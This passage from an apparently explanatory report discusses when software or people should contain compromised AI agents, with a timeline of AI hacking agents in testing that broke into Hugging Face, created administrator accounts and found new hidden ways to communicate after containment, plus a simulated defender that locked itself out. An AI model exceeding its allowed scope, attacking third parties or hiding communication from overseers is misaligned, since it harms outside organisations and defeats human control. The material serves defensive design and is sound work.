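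When the limit trips, software should stop suspending whole agents on weak evidence and call an engineer. It shouldn't restore any agent's access. If it did nothing more, an attacker could set off three alarms with harmless-looking tricks, wait for the protection to switch off, and then steal from a fourth session. It is safer to also hold outgoing payments from every agent while their other work continues. Hard rules, such as the one against using a key in two places at once, should stay active throughout.

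The same limit should cover warnings from other organisations. If the supplier portal reports 40 compromised agents in a minute, the company should phone the portal's operator to confirm before it revokes 40 certificates.

### The response to the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

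| Date in 2026 | Detection or decision | Access withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders trace it to a test of the agents, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | none |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads responders to an unauthorised user with lasting access. | OpenAI revokes the agents' credentials and takes the affected system offline. |
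| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. | none |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. | Hugging Face cuts the agents' network access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible. | By then it has revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens. |
| 19 July | A third alert, about unusual identity-related calls, reaches OpenAI. | see below |
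| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company. | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Hugging Face has already replaced two of the credentials. |

Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI started revoking credentials on 19 July, but the technical report dates OpenAI's containment measures to 20 July. The time of Hugging Face's cut-off comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's later report and lists the last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

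People made the decisions at OpenAI, and one looks poor in hindsight. On 27 June responders had found the right test and understood part of what the agents were doing, but eight days passed before anyone revoked a credential. OpenAI says some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. An automatic stop on 27 June might have ended that test, but it might not have prevented the July intrusion, which took place in later tests and used a different flaw.

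When the agents were restarted on 7 July, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know how the agents had been communicating with one another, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to do it. Revoking credentials on 5 July had removed the agents' access but not the cause of the problem. The decision to restore access needs at least as much care as the decision to revoke it, and it is seldom urgent.

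Software detected the intrusion at Hugging Face, using AI models to separate security signals from everyday noise. But according to noze, the company conceded in its report that several security tools had produced signals during the attack and nobody had raised their priority. The intrusion also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

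There is little outside evidence on the response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' conduct from 26 June to 13 July, before OpenAI's containment. The account of 19 and 20 July comes from OpenAI itself.

### Can people keep pace?

The best argument for automation is that agents work faster than anyone can review. Valente and Zalewski argue that companies now process data too quickly for manual oversight or after-the-fact security reviews. At two calls a second, the invoice agent makes 172,800 calls a day. A clerk who spent 30 seconds on each would need 60 days to check one day's calls.

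The Hugging Face attack supports this less clearly than one might expect. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, a period that includes two days before the production systems were compromised. The average was fewer than three actions a minute. On the busiest day, for which noze gives 7,677 actions, it was about five a minute. These are minimum figures, because investigators may not have recovered every action, but an engineer who had responded within an hour could have cut the attack short by days. The long delays came before anyone recognised how serious the signals were.

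Software can help with that step without making the decision. Hugging Face had AI models analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. A reviewer who depends on such a tool should test it with realistic attack data before an incident.

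A single destructive call can still do harm before any reviewer can respond, so software needs to enforce a hard rule on such calls without waiting for a person. Where possible, the rule should pause the action itself. A person can then take ten minutes to review a payment, however fast the agent works.

### Can software stop essential work?

The main reason to have a person review revocations is the harm a mistaken one can do. A hospital's agent might order medicines overnight, or a payroll agent might have one hour to send its file to the bank. Software that revoked either agent's credentials at the wrong moment could do more harm than many intruders would. The Entra lockouts show that such mistakes can hit several organisations on the same morning, and the people needed to fix them may be among those locked out.

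Automated defenders can lock themselves out too. In another scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a defender running a model called alias2-mini detected the attacker within about 20 minutes and cleaned up an earlier break-in. It then cut off its own access, which left the network undefended from the fourth hour. It had also never replaced the stolen credentials, so the attacker's main route stayed open, and the defender's work didn't measurably reduce the attacker's success. This was one model in one simulated network, but guarding against a lockout takes little work. The invoice company should keep an emergency administrator account that no automatic rule can disable, store its credential offline, and alert two people whenever anyone uses the account.

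An attacker who can trigger a containment, as with the canary and the emailed invoice, can also time it to do the most damage, such as just before payroll is due. A human reviewer offers some protection because they might notice that the alarm came ten minutes before a deadline, just after the agent read a message from a stranger.

Much of this objection concerns revocation and long suspensions. Ghifiardi, whose canary also caught a legitimate agent, recommends narrow, reversible responses to such alarms, and in those tests a block expired after 15 minutes. Such a short interruption does little harm, even if an attacker provoked it. But a block that expires by itself also lets a real intruder back in if the reviewer is late, so the invoice company should use automatic expiry only for actions that can't move money and keep the hold on payments until somebody lifts it.

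For an agent whose work can't stop, the company should prepare a fallback in advance. The payroll agent could leave last month's file ready for a manager to send by hand, with corrections to follow. Containing the agent by mistake then takes an hour of the manager's time instead of causing a missed payday, so software can safely act on weaker evidence. Without a fallback, the company must choose at every alarm between stopping the work and leaving a possibly compromised agent running, and any hesitation gives an attacker more time.

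Attackers can also exploit human review. An attacker who knows that a person must approve every containment can act at 03:00, or raise dozens of false alarms first. Human review protects the company only if a reviewer is awake and has time to assess the alert.

### A decision table

The table combines strength of evidence, reversibility and the harm an interruption would cause. The company has to decide beforehand which agents count as harmful to interrupt. One workable definition is that an agent counts if stopping it for an hour would cost more than $5,000 or endanger someone.

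| Evidence | Containment under consideration | Cost of interruption | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak sign | any | any | a person, after an alert | the agent continues under closer watch |
| Several signs that pass the suspension threshold | reversible | low | software acts; a person reviews within 20 minutes | the containment stays |
| Several signs that pass the suspension threshold | reversible | high | software holds only the risky actions; a person decides on a full suspension | the hold stays |
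| Several signs that pass the suspension threshold | irreversible | low or high | a person; software applies the reversible measure from the rows above while it waits | the reversible measure stays |
| Near-proof of misuse, such as use of a canary key | reversible | low or high | software acts; a person reviews at once and starts the fallback if there is one | the containment stays |
| Near-proof that someone copied the key | irreversible | low | software revokes and informs a person | the revocation stands |
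| Near-proof that someone copied the key | irreversible | high | software blocks harmful actions at once; a person starts the fallback and confirms the revocation | software revokes after five minutes |

The three new bank accounts belong in the second row, where the software acted and a clerk reviewed the action, and the key in two places belongs in the sixth. An alarm just before the bank run is an exception to the first row, because waiting would add so much to the loss that one weak sign can justify holding payments.

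The last column needs the most thought. At night, a rule that asks a person and waits for a reply before acting only sends an alert. The five-minute limit in the last row is a compromise that gives an engineer time to switch to the fallback. The thief can do little in the meantime because harmful actions are already blocked.

### Overriding a decision

Anyone in the security team should be able to contain an agent by hand, without a second approval. Lifting a containment is riskier and should have stricter requirements. At the invoice company, the engineer on call can end a suspension that followed weak evidence. Restoring the right to make payments after strong evidence takes two people, one from security and one from finance. Neither may be the person who authorised the agent, because an attacker might control that person's account. In Valente and Zalewski's design, some containments likewise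 end only when the security team lifts them.

No AI model should be allowed to lift a containment, including the one that raised the alarm, because an attacker who has misled one model with a hidden instruction could try the same on another.

The people who change the rules should be different from those who handle alarms. In Microsoft's Defender, only two kinds of administrator can configure automatic disruption, and approving or rejecting a pending response requires separate permissions. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an engineer can release a user or device from the incident's page. Microsoft lists automatic and manual actions together.

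The invoice company's log should do the same, with one entry for each decision. For the three bank accounts, the entry for the release might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | incident-0931 |
| Rule and version | bank-detail changes, version 12 |
| Software's action | removed two permissions and held three payments at 14:00:01 |
| Evidence shown | three changed accounts and a score of 64, with a fingerprint of the screen |
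| Decision | restore both permissions and release the payments at 14:20:00 |
| Who decided | the engineer on call, who signed in with a security key |
| Reason | all three suppliers confirmed by telephone that the same group had bought them |
| Second approval | not needed, because the evidence was weak |
| Expires | does not expire; the cause is known |

The fingerprint lets an auditor confirm later what the engineer saw, even if someone has since changed the underlying records. The log should be stored where neither the agent nor the engineer can edit it. The software should write the entry before it lifts the containment, and should leave the containment in place if it can't write the entry.

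A decision to leave an agent running also needs an entry. On 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that the test need not stop. A 24-hour expiry time on that decision would have reopened the question the next day, a week before the second alert. The invoice company can set the same expiry time whenever an engineer closes an alarm without finding a cause. The alarm then reopens after a day and goes to a different engineer, who sees the first engineer's reason for closing it and anything the agent has done since.
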